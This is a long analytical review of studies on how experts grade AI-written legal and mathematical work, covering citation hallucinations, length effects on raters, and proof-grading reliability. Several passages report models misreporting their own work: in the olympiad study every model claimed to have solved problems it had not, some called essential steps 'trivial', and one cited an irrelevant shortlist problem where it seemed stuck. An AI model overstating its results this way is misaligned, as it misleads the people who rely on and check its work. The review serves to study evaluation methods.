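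Nyarko's lab has since measured how much length can matter when lawyers choose between texts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys compare legal work that an AI model had written at three levels of quality, which the researchers created by asking for more or less depth, precision, nuance and so on. Attorneys chose the higher-quality version 66.9% of the time, but it was usually also longer. So the researchers regenerated the lower-quality versions to reverse which was longer, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the attorneys' above-chance preference was associated with length.

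Yang and colleagues don't call this a bias, because good legal work may need more words. Their tasks were also much longer than a student's question, and both texts in each pair came from an AI, so the 66% doesn't apply to the professors. But the same experiment would work there. Researchers could cut the AI's answers to the length of the professors', or give the professors time to write more, and see how much of the AI's lead remains. Yang and colleagues also warn that raters can agree closely because they respond to the same surface cues. This warning applies directly to the argument from agreement in the other paper, which has the same senior author, Nyarko.

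### Sixteen judges among the authors

The judges were almost certainly among the paper's 21 authors. Five of the authors are from Stanford, and the other 16 come from 14 law schools, which matches the numbers of judges and schools in the study. Salinas and colleagues list all 16 as contributors to data curation. Most have no other listed role, but Ian Ayres of Yale also helped to conceive the study and Sanga helped to write the first draft. The authors declare no competing interests.

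Co-authorship probably doesn't explain the 75%. A judge who wanted a striking result would have had to recognize the AI's answers to favor them. Judges also had some reason to hope the professors would win, since their own answers were in the competition.

The judges may still have been able to tell which answers came from AI. They knew that some did and what the study was about. They also saw all the pairs for one question together, so they might have noticed that some answers resembled one another. In the study of emergency patients, researchers asked the raters to guess whether each list came from an AI or a doctor. Salinas and colleagues report no such test. In the Stanford interview, Nyarko says that no professor reported being able to tell the AI answers apart, but that he can't rule out that some could.

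Co-authorship matters more for interpreting the results. The same 16 people supplied the questions, the human answers and the standard of quality, then co-authored the paper, which concludes that their agreement reflects a professional standard. Three of them, Ayres, Gregory Klass and Rebecca Stone, also wrote the casebook. The 16 professors volunteered from a pool of 60, and 38% of them taught at top-14 law schools, compared with 22% of the pool. All 2,918 choices reflect the opinions of these 16 people. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that the standard they estimate belongs to this group and may not extend to other law teachers. Judges with no other part in the study could test whether it does.

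### Reactions

Much of the public response has come from the trade press and blogs. Above the Law's *Did Chat GPT Just Replace Law School Office Hours* (2026) asks whether the sample was big enough, but mostly accepts that AI can answer students' questions as well as the best professors. A longer critique, Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, accepts that the style test weakens the simplest version of the objection that judges merely liked the AI's polish. Boston worries mainly that a model that reliably captures the middle of the profession would make teaching more uniform. He argues that law depends on disagreement, and that some of the best teaching happens when a professor rejects the usual way of framing a question.

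Agreement as a standard also has a problem with unusual answers. When most judges prefer the conventional answer, an unusual one loses, and the win rate doesn't show whether it lost because it was wrong or because it was unusual. German examination law treats the two cases differently. According to Nagl, examiners may not mark a solution wrong, even if they prefer another, when it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. They may still give it fewer points if the argument is weak. Nagl also points out that a bare preference comes without reasons. The judges in the contracts study could leave comments, but the researchers encouraged them to do so sparingly, to save time.

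Salinas and colleagues had already conceded some of Boston's other points, including that the study measured professors' preferences, not how much students learn. On style, Nyarko said in the Stanford interview that a sizable part of the AI's lead remains after accounting for the measured features.

In the same interview, Nyarko describes an informal experiment with a different result. His team had an AI model draft a company's charter from a summary of the deal. The charter looked fine to Nyarko, who teaches contracts but does not specialize in venture financing. He learned it was bad only because a colleague who does specialize in it checked the draft and called it trash. The model did much better once the team gave it standard industry templates and a more structured procedure. The professors in the tutoring study were better placed to spot mistakes than Nyarko was, because they were judging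 answers in a subject they taught every year.

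## Law: well-written analysis checked against the sources

Nyarko's colleague knew from experience in venture financing that the charter was bad. Other faults in legal writing are easier to establish because anyone with the sources can check for them. American lawyers usually support a claim about the law by citing an earlier court decision. A reader can check whether the case exists, whether the court held what the writer says, and whether a later court has overruled the decision. These checks provide ground truth for individual steps of an argument, even when nobody can say for certain which side should win.

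### Real cases that don't support the claim

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran these checks on three commercial research tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, which comes from Westlaw's parent company. All three first search a legal database and then pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. Vendors had advertised this method as a way to avoid hallucinations, or false output. The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong:

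- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation
- 70 about a particular jurisdiction or an area of law that had changed
- 22 that contained a false premise
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

They then read each answer along with the sources it cited. An answer was *incorrect* if it contained any factually inaccurate information. A correct answer was *misgrounded* if it cited a source for a key claim but the source didn't support the claim or didn't apply. In their example, an answer correctly says that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case about warning suspects before questioning them. Incorrect and misgrounded answers both counted as hallucinations. Refusals, and correct answers with no citation for their key claims, counted as incomplete.

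| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. GPT-4, working without a database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

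Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise the share with errors from 21% to about 31%. Length would then explain a little under half of the gap between the two. The contracts professors tended to choose longer answers, and nobody checked whether the extra sentences were true.

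The questions were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They also don't show how common misgrounding is, because Magesh and colleagues assessed the citations only when the answer was otherwise correct. An answer that got the law wrong and cited a real case for it counts as incorrect rather than misgrounded. But of the 16 examples that the article prints for Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, 13 name a real case and get something about it wrong.

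### Why these errors are hard to spot

In one example, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as establishing that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as the return of part of the money. The case is real and addresses this question, but the Court held the opposite.

A database search tends to find cases on the right topic, so a wrongly cited case is rarely as obviously irrelevant as *Miranda* would be in a discussion of marriage. Bad searches contributed to only 20% of Westlaw's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61%. The tool had often found relevant documents and then misdescribed them.

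Court opinions make this easy to do, because they contain a good deal of law that the court doesn't endorse. A judge may set out the losing side's argument, the ruling under appeal and the older rule before rejecting all three. Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected the argument. It attributed to the Alaska Supreme Court a position that the court had reversed. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars, from a case called *Arturo D.*, as current law. In support it cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*

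A sentence taken from the wrong part of an opinion is still authentic legal writing, with the right vocabulary and a plausible rule. A rater who has only the text can judge whether the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the stated rule. To judge whether it is also sound, the rater would have to check the rule against the cited opinion. The citation may even discourage the rater from checking, whereas a rule stated without one is visibly unsupported.

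A specialist who remembers the case might notice the error, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that AI models' citations have shifted away from the landmark cases lawyers are most likely to remember. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. Newer models also cite more cases per document, which leaves more to check.

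### Newer models and tools

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. For GPT-3.5, around 25% of citations were to cases that don't exist or gave a real case the wrong name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the rise may not have continued. The figures don't count citations of real, correctly named cases that don't support the claim.

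Such cases now make up a large part of the problem in court. According to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. The true share may well be higher, because people can identify an invented case in minutes by searching for it, but they have to read a real one to notice that it has been misdescribed. The growth in the total is weak evidence of whether models are getting worse, since more people are using them and more judges are looking for hallucinations.

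Demir also tested one reason why models cite the wrong authority. The test gives a model a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and asks which of five holdings belongs there. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the text-generating models, choosing correctly 88.2% of the time. Demir then added the option "none of these" to every item and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. When no holding was right, the six text-generating models still chose one between 38% and 86% of the time, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 38%. Most of the six were small or cheap models, and those that could reason ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better. But the experiment shows how a model can seem reliable when the right authority is among the options and still cite a wrong one when it isn't.

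Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do the checking instead. They planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs, added some false case summaries written by AI models, and let GPT-5 look up the citations. It caught 84.4% of all the errors and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its combined accuracy score of 55.0% implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A few of those may have been real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs, since it also found errors in briefs written before language models were in use. A lawyer who used it would still have to read the cases it flagged, and would miss about one in six misrepresented holdings.

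Recent evidence on commercial research tools is more limited. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and a group of lawyers on 200 US research questions. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and contained no incorrect elements. LLRX reports accuracy of 80% for ChatGPT and 78% to 81% for the legal products. These rates equal or exceed the lawyers' accuracy, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), but roughly one AI answer in five still contained an error.

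The Vals study did not include a LexisNexis or Westlaw product. Both companies have released new products since the 2024 test, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out, so the rates in the table are for tools that lawyers may no longer be using. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research on legal AI, finds that the tools change faster than evaluations of them appear, and that each evaluation tests particular tools on particular tasks.

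### Better marks without clear gains in accuracy

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2025, reports a randomized trial of how using AI tools affects grades on legal writing. The researchers gave 127 law students six realistic assignments, such as writing a client email or a legal memo. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches a database, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism without knowing who had used AI.

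Three of those five criteria concern presentation, and marks rose mainly on those three. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that overall quality improved on four of the six assignments, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Both tools made the work clearer, better organized and more professional. o1-preview also improved the analysis on three assignments. Accuracy results were mixed. The clearest gain came with o1-preview on an assignment about a single document the researchers supplied. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that Vincent AI lowered accuracy on one assignment.

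The researchers also counted hallucinations, such as made-up cases. They found 11 in the work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent AI and 4 without AI. So o1-preview, which raised the marks for analysis, also came with the most hallucinations, as one would fear if graders were rewarding text that merely sounds like good analysis. But each condition produced about 254 pieces of work, so the 11 hallucinations affected at most about 4% of the work done with o1-preview. The counts are also too small to prove a difference between o1-preview and no AI. If o1-preview had no effect, 15 hallucinations would still split at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time.

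There is also some evidence that the graders could distinguish analysis from polish. Vincent AI also made the students' writing more polished, but without a comparable improvement in their marks for analysis. If polish alone explained the higher analysis marks with o1-preview, Vincent AI should have raised those marks too, although its effect on overall quality was smaller. Most likely, o1-preview helped students find more issues and develop them further. That doesn't mean the added analysis was correct, and accuracy marks showed no clear improvement on most assignments.

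### Grading against a professor's answer

Checking citations covers only part of an argument. To grade the rest, examiners often compare it with a reference answer. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, including 2,841 open questions with reference answers by the professors. Three AI models graded each open answer, and the lowest score counted, to offset any tendency to score too high. GPT-5 had the highest average, 70 out of 100.

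Three legal experts also scored 50 of the answers from 0 to 10. The correlation between two experts averaged 0.70, but weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.49, and their scores differed by 1.95 points on average. A consistent difference in strictness lowers kappa but doesn't affect the correlation. The experts therefore ranked the answers fairly similarly but disagreed about how good they were. Magesh and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.77 when a reviewer who hadn't seen the original labels relabeled 48 answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. It is easier to agree on three labels than on eleven scores, but that reviewer could also settle many doubts by opening the cited case.

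Fan and colleagues conclude that the AI graders can stand in for experts. For each of the three experts, the AI score was closer than that expert's score to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. This is good evidence that the AI scores reflect these experts' judgments, but weaker evidence that they measure sound reasoning, because the researchers tuned the grading instructions to follow the structure of the professors' answers and to penalize errors such as invented statutes. An answer that reaches a defensible result by a different route could lose points.

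The score for an open question also combines the conclusion with the analysis, so it can't show how often a right conclusion rests on bad analysis. An experiment with the multiple-choice questions gives a rough indication of how often this happens. Each of 385 questions listed five statements and asked which were correct, so there were 2^5 = 32 possible answers. A model that sees all 32 has to judge every statement correctly. If it sees only the right answer and three wrong ones chosen at random, it can often find the right one by elimination. Knowing whether three of the five statements are correct is enough about 73% of the time.

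Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 68.6% of the time with four options and 35.6% with all 32. So of the questions it got right with four options, it got at least 48% wrong when it had to judge every statement. For DeepSeek-V3, which fell from 58.6% to 16.0%, the figure is at least 73%. Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, and elimination is a good way to take a test, but a lawyer advising a client has no list of four options and has to judge all five statements correctly.

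### A sound structure with a misapplied case

Suppose a buyer of a building in California wants to open a grocery store there, although a covenant in the deed forbids it. The following paragraph is invented, but it is based on a real error by Westlaw's tool:

> The issue is whether the seller can enforce the covenant against running a grocery store. A court will not enforce a restriction on the use of property if doing so would be inequitable. In *Doo v. Packwood*, 265 Cal. App. 2d 752 (1968), the court held a covenant against running a grocery store unenforceable on this ground. The covenant in this deed imposes the same restriction, so the seller probably cannot enforce it.

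The paragraph states the issue, gives a rule, applies it and reaches a conclusion, in the order law schools teach. If the description of *Doo* were true, the conclusion would be reasonable, and "probably" would be a suitable hedge. A rater who scored the paragraph for organization, clarity and logic would have little reason to mark it down.

The case exists, so a check for invented citations would pass it. It also concerns a covenant against a grocery store. But it was the trial court that found the covenant unenforceable, and the cited decision reversed that finding. To discover this, a reader has to open the opinion and work out which of the two rulings it describes is the court's own. The reader should then look up how later courts have treated the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds other checks, including whether the authority comes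 from the right jurisdiction and whether it fits the stage of the lawsuit. If the building were in Nevada, a California decision would not bind the court even if the paragraph described it correctly.

Two careful lawyers would agree on the answers to most of these questions. Once they have corrected the error, *Doo* supports the seller, and the buyer's lawyer has to argue that this covenant is different, perhaps because the neighborhood has changed since the seller wrote it. The lawyers have to use judgment to decide how much change is enough and how much weight a court should give to a decision from 1968. They could read every case on the subject and still disagree about whether the buyer has the better argument.

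## Mathematics: competition proofs graded line by line

Mathematicians seldom have to weigh one authority against another, because each line of a proof either follows from earlier lines and known theorems or it doesn't. If an essential line doesn't follow, the proof fails. Graders can therefore check whether each line follows instead of rating the overall quality of the reasoning, and competition mathematics provides the best evidence of what happens when they do.

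### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

The first large comparisons of outcome and process grading in mathematics were about training, where a developer can reward a model for right answers or for right steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school word problems. Some models earned rewards only for right answers, while others learned to imitate worked solutions people had written. The researchers then took 200 right answers from each model and asked two raters, who had a correct solution to compare with, to find the first step with a major mistake, if there was one.

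| How the model learned | How the researchers chose among its 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Scoring program trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Scoring program trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
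| Imitation, then rewards for right steps | Scoring program trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When answers were chosen the same way, the two kinds of training produced nearly the same number of wrong answers. They differed much more in how often a right answer came with a faulty step, which outcome grading can't detect. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to calculate how many masks he needs every two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

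Uesato and colleagues write that every model they rewarded directly for answers had faulty steps in at least 12.4% of its right answers, but their table includes one at 3.7%, which had first been trained to imitate worked solutions. The raters disagreed a great deal. For the model at 12.4%, both raters found a fault in only 2.1% of the solutions, while at least one did in 22.8%. Assuming the raters were equally strict, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.05 for this model and between 0.09 and 0.35 for the others in the table. The averages may still rank the models correctly, but the verdicts on individual solutions were too unreliable to be of much use.

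*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) was a larger study with harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at each solution's first wrong step. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers trained one scoring program on these labels and another on whether the final answers were right, then used each program to pick one solution from many. The program trained on steps picked a right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, which the models could not have seen in training, it picked a right answer to 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the program trained on final answers.

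So judgments about steps helped predict something anyone could check without an expert, which few of the medical and legal ratings have done. But Lightman and colleagues scored the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they did not show that the steps were sound. The two programs had also learned from different solutions, and the one trained on answers had more than ten times as many. In a smaller experiment that used identical solutions, the program trained on steps still did better, although its step labels came from the large scoring program rather than from people.

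Both teams also benefited from working in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so checking answers indirectly checks steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a scoring program only on answer labels and found that it agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, more often than with the answer labels themselves (77%). They warn that this may not hold in other fields.

### Clear writing and almost no points

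In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that did well on answer-only contests could also write proofs. The best of their six models, all from early 2025, had matched top human competitors on the AIME, a contest with numerical answers that American students take to qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model attempted the six problems of the 2025 olympiad four times. The four judges had been on national teams for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection. Two judges independently marked each solution without seeing the model's name.

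Each problem was worth seven points, and the marking scheme awarded points only for mathematical steps. The first problem asks for a proof that, when *n* is odd and large enough, every digit of *n*^*k* in base 2*n* exceeds a given number. A solution earned one point for a formula giving each digit, three for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound, and one for finishing. Judges withheld the last point if the solution hadn't proved that *n*^*k* has at most *k* digits. Vocabulary earned no points, although it can earn a doctor a point under R-IDEA.

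DeepSeek's R1 did best, with an average of 2.0 points out of 42, or just under 5%. None of the nearly 150 solutions earned full marks, yet every model consistently claimed to have solved the problems. The judges also noted the first faulty step in each solution, which was most often a flaw in the logic, such as an unjustified leap. OpenAI's o3-mini frequently called essential steps "trivial".

Petrov and colleagues found the solutions by o3-mini and o1-pro generally clear, logical and easy to interpret, but these solutions earned only 0.9 and 1.2 points. Solutions by Google's Flash-Thinking were chaotic and barely interpretable, and earned 1.8. Proofs that look clear and logical can therefore earn almost no points, and a rater who scored these texts for organization and clarity would have ranked the models misleadingly. Every model scored too close to zero for these results to show that clearer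 writing goes with worse reasoning.

Models have improved much since then. A later version of the same paper tested eleven models, and the best averaged around 30%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six IMO problems (Scientific American, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*). The IMO's president confirmed that Google DeepMind's model scored 35 out of 42 points and said the graders had found most of its solutions easy to follow (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks on the 2026 problems (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, 2026).

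In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) have retired their competition tests in favor of research problems. They also ask models to prove false statements. On the August 2026 set, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, never claimed to have proved one. The scores from early 2025 are therefore of historical interest, but the grading methods are still useful.

### Five thousand proofs, pass or fail

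The largest test of these methods is *The Open Proof Corpus*, which Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) assembled in four weeks. It contains 5,062 proofs by six AI models for 1,010 problems, about 84% of them at high-school olympiad level and the rest from undergraduate contests. The 13 judges had similar backgrounds to those in the earlier study. For each proof, a judge saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name. The judge then marked the proof correct or incorrect, wrote a short justification, and could highlight the sentences that decided the verdict. Judges could also abstain, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of the proofs.

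The instructions defined a pass as a proof that would earn at least five of seven points. Judges could pass a proof with a small calculation error that was easy to fix or a missed special case that was easy to prove. They had to fail a proof that generalized from a pattern without proving it, called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, or relied on a theorem they couldn't quickly find online. Judges passed 43% of the proofs.

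One failed step by R1 shows what a judge has to notice. R1 was trying to show that a certain expression is at least 2 for positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* whose product is 1. Let *S* be the sum of their cube roots. R1 correctly showed that

expression ≥ 3 − *S*/3

and also that *S* ≥ 3. It then replaced *S* with 3 and concluded that the expression is at least 3 − 1 = 2. But *S* is subtracted, so a larger *S* makes the bound weaker. If *a* and *b* are 8 and *c* is 1/64, *S* is 4.25 and the bound is only about 1.58. The conclusion happens to be true, the tools are standard, and every line but one is right. Someone who skims the proof for its general quality could easily approve it.

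Other failures involved citations that were often irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions. G8 is a real geometry problem, but many of the solutions had nothing to do with geometry. The citations appeared where the model seemed to be stuck.

Part of the corpus comes from contests that require only a final answer, so it can be used to see what grading only the answer misses. The researchers had judges check the proofs in solutions with right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by only 8%, but o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. If these are percentage points, o3 had answered nearly 90% of the problems correctly, and about a third of its right answers lacked a valid proof.

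Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar mismatch between answers and proofs on other olympiad problems. R1 and o3 scored almost the same on short-answer questions, at 60.8% and 61.1%. On a separate set of easier proof problems, which experts marked out of seven, R1 earned 29.0% of the points and o3 earned 54.8%.

However, o3 wrote fewer valid proofs than o4-mini in the corpus but beat it by 54.8% to 37.6% in the study by Luong and colleagues. The difference in problems may fully explain this, but the grading standards also differed. The corpus judges had to fail a proof that skipped a difficult step, on the assumption that the model couldn't fill it in. A terse but sound argument could therefore fail, so o3's 30% may partly reflect how much it wrote down rather than how much it had worked out.

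### How often a judge is wrong

Two judges graded about 10% of the corpus, and they agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Since judges passed a little under half of the corpus overall, chance agreement would be about 51%, which puts kappa near 0.80. The researchers had deliberately chosen problems that models would solve about half the time. The coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had missed an error.

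Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Suppose each judge gives the wrong verdict with probability *p*, and the judges' mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, with probability (1 − *p*)², or when both are wrong, with probability *p*². So

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This simplifies to 2*p*² − 2*p* + 0.096 = 0, and the smaller solution is *p* = 0.051, or about 5%. The other solution is about 95%, because judges who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often. Choosing 5% therefore assumes that former olympiad contestants are mostly right. The sample was limited, so the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 88% to 93%, which allows an error rate between roughly 4% and 6%.

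An error rate of 5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many of the proofs are valid. Take 100 proofs of which 20 are valid, about what the best models managed on problems from the IMO shortlist. A judge passes 19 of the 20 valid proofs and 4 of the 80 invalid ones. Of the 23 that pass, 4 are wrong, or 17%. Other mixes give very different results:

| Valid proofs in the set | Invalid among those a judge passes | Valid among those a judge fails |
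| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 1% |
| 43% | 7% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |

When a model rarely writes valid proofs, a passing grade is weak evidence that a proof is valid. As models improve, failing grades become less reliable. If 90% of a model's proofs are valid, nearly a third of the proofs that a judge fails are valid.

The calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally likely, but the coordinator's finding suggests that judges passed bad proofs more often than they failed good ones. Suppose they never failed a good proof. Then the 57% of proofs that a judge fails are all invalid, and a second judge wrongly passes some share *q* of them. Either judge could be the one who misses the error, so 0.096 = 2 × 0.57 × *q*, and *q* is about 8%. At that rate, if 20 of every 100 proofs were valid, about a quarter of the passes would be wrong.

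The assumption that judges err independently matters more. When two judges disagree, one of them is wrong, so the average error rate is at least half of the 9.6% disagreement rate, or 4.8%. The 5% estimate is therefore close to the lowest rate consistent with the data. The true rate could be higher if some flaws are so subtle that every judge misses them, because those proofs count as agreement. If 5% of proofs contained such a flaw, and judges made independent mistakes on the rest just often enough to keep agreement at 90.4%, each judge would be wrong about 10% of the time.

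Two judges may well miss the same flaw, since a flaw that one former contestant overlooks is probably harder than average for another to spot. After the first several hundred proofs, judges also saw a summary by o4-mini that listed up to four possible problems with the proof. Judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate, but two judges who read the same list may both pay less attention to a flaw that isn't on it. The researchers found no significant change in how closely the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's own. This suggests that the summaries didn't bias judges toward o4-mini's verdicts, but it doesn't measure whether two judges with the same summary overlook the same flaws.

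In the example with 20 valid proofs in 100, accepting only proofs that two independent judges pass would cut the share of accepted proofs that are invalid from 17% to about 1%. A second judge helps less when both judges tend to make the same mistakes, and doesn't help at all with flaws that everyone misses.

### Why these grades mean more than a quality score

Where the studies allow a comparison, kappa for the physiotherapy lecturers' and contracts professors' ratings was far below 0.80. Some of the difference surely comes from the subject, since mathematicians have firmer standards for whether one step follows from another. The researchers also recruited motivated judges, ran a pilot with about 300 proofs and talked to any judge who disagreed with others unusually often. But three features of the grading probably helped too, and people in other fields could copy them.

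The judges answered a precise question. "Would this earn at least five of seven points?" has a definite meaning for people who grew up with olympiads, and the instructions settled many of the borderline cases. The question also matches the way proofs fail. Suppose a reader is 99% sure of each of 19 steps in a 20-step proof but only 10% sure of the other. The average is about 95%, but the proof needs every step. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all the steps hold is 0.99^19 × 0.10, or about 8%. Lightman and colleagues scored solutions by multiplying in this way.

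A general quality score tends to work like an average, as does a checklist such as R-IDEA, where a clinical error might lower the score by one point in ten. In the marking guidelines of Luong and colleagues, by contrast, a proof with minor errors gets 6 out of 7, and one that is mostly incorrect but contains some relevant results gets 1. Experts may give marks in between, but a fatal error should lower the mark by more than a point or two.

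Writing precise grading instructions takes work, even in mathematics. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues wrote theirs with the judges, then revised them after the pilot because some ambiguities and borderline cases remained.

Judges also had to justify their verdicts, which for a failed proof usually means pointing to the faulty step. If one judge fails R1's proof because the last inequality goes the wrong way, the other can check that line and will probably concede. This is how the coordinator could tell an overlooked error from a difference in standards. Two lecturers who give an answer 6 and 9 for conceptual reasoning can't settle their disagreement this way, because neither has made a claim the other can check. Judges who pass a proof have no faulty step to cite, so one who read carefully and one who skimmed can submit much the same justification, which may be why most of the disagreements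 came from flaws that one judge had missed.

These features don't guarantee agreement. Raters in the study by Uesato and colleagues had a correct solution and a definition of a major mistake, and had to identify the first bad step, yet their kappas were below 0.4. They were grading solutions with right answers, where faults are rarer and often amount to odd wording like "2 days in a day". None of the studies here had the same judges grade the same proofs both ways, which would be the direct test.

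The third feature, the official solution, shows judges which steps are difficult. In a geometry problem, "clearly these angles are equal" may be harmless or may skip the whole problem, and a judge who knows a solution can tell which more quickly. But that judge may also mark down a proof that takes another route. Lightman and colleagues therefore gave their labellers only the final answer, while Petrov and colleagues told their judges to award points for valid approaches that the marking scheme didn't anticipate.

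## Mathematics: research proofs and disagreement about insight

Judges of contest proofs usually have an official solution, and they know that level of mathematics well. A research proof may rest on papers that few mathematicians have read, and referees also care whether it contains a new idea. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to judge both correctness and insight. The benchmark, updated in 2026, has 77 problems, ranging from hard oral-exam questions for graduate students to 23 that the contributors describe as open research questions. Models can search the web and run mathematical software before submitting a proof. The mathematician who wrote the problem then grades the proof without knowing which model produced it.

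The main grade measures overall progress, from 0 for none to 3 for a complete solution. Graders also answer eight yes-or-no questions, four about mistakes and four about achievements. One of the achievements is insight, which the instructions describe as creative problem-solving or a novel approach.

### Agreement on the answer but not on the fault

To see how much the grades depend on the grader, Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians grade the answers to 18 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgments:

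| What the graders judged | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the end result is correct | 93.7% |
| Whether the model understood the problem | 81.5% |
| Whether the answer makes useful progress | 75.9% |
| Whether it contains hallucinated facts | 74.4% |
| Whether it misunderstands a concept | 74.0% |
| Whether it contains a miscalculation | 70.4% |
| Whether it shows mathematical insight | 68.9% |
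| Whether its logic is incorrect | 66.7% |

(The figures leave out pairs in which either grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable".)

Graders agreed far more about whether the result was right than about whether the proof showed insight. They agreed no better about incorrect logic than about insight, although whether one step follows from another should be among the least subjective questions in mathematics. The last two rows differ by only about three of the 144 pairs, so their order isn't meaningful, but both are clearly below the first row.

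The paper gives no kappa for these eight questions. If graders answered yes about half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be roughly 0.87 for the end result, 0.38 for insight and 0.33 for incorrect logic. If the answers were less evenly split, all three values would be lower.

On overall progress, graders gave the same mark in 56.2% of cases and were within one point in 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.40. Lopsided scores explained the low kappa for o1-preview's test plans, but not this one. Exact agreement of 56.2% and a kappa of 0.40 imply a chance agreement of 27%, close to the 25% expected if graders used all four marks equally often. The judges of contest proofs in the Open Proof Corpus had a kappa near 0.80, but they only had to choose between pass and fail.

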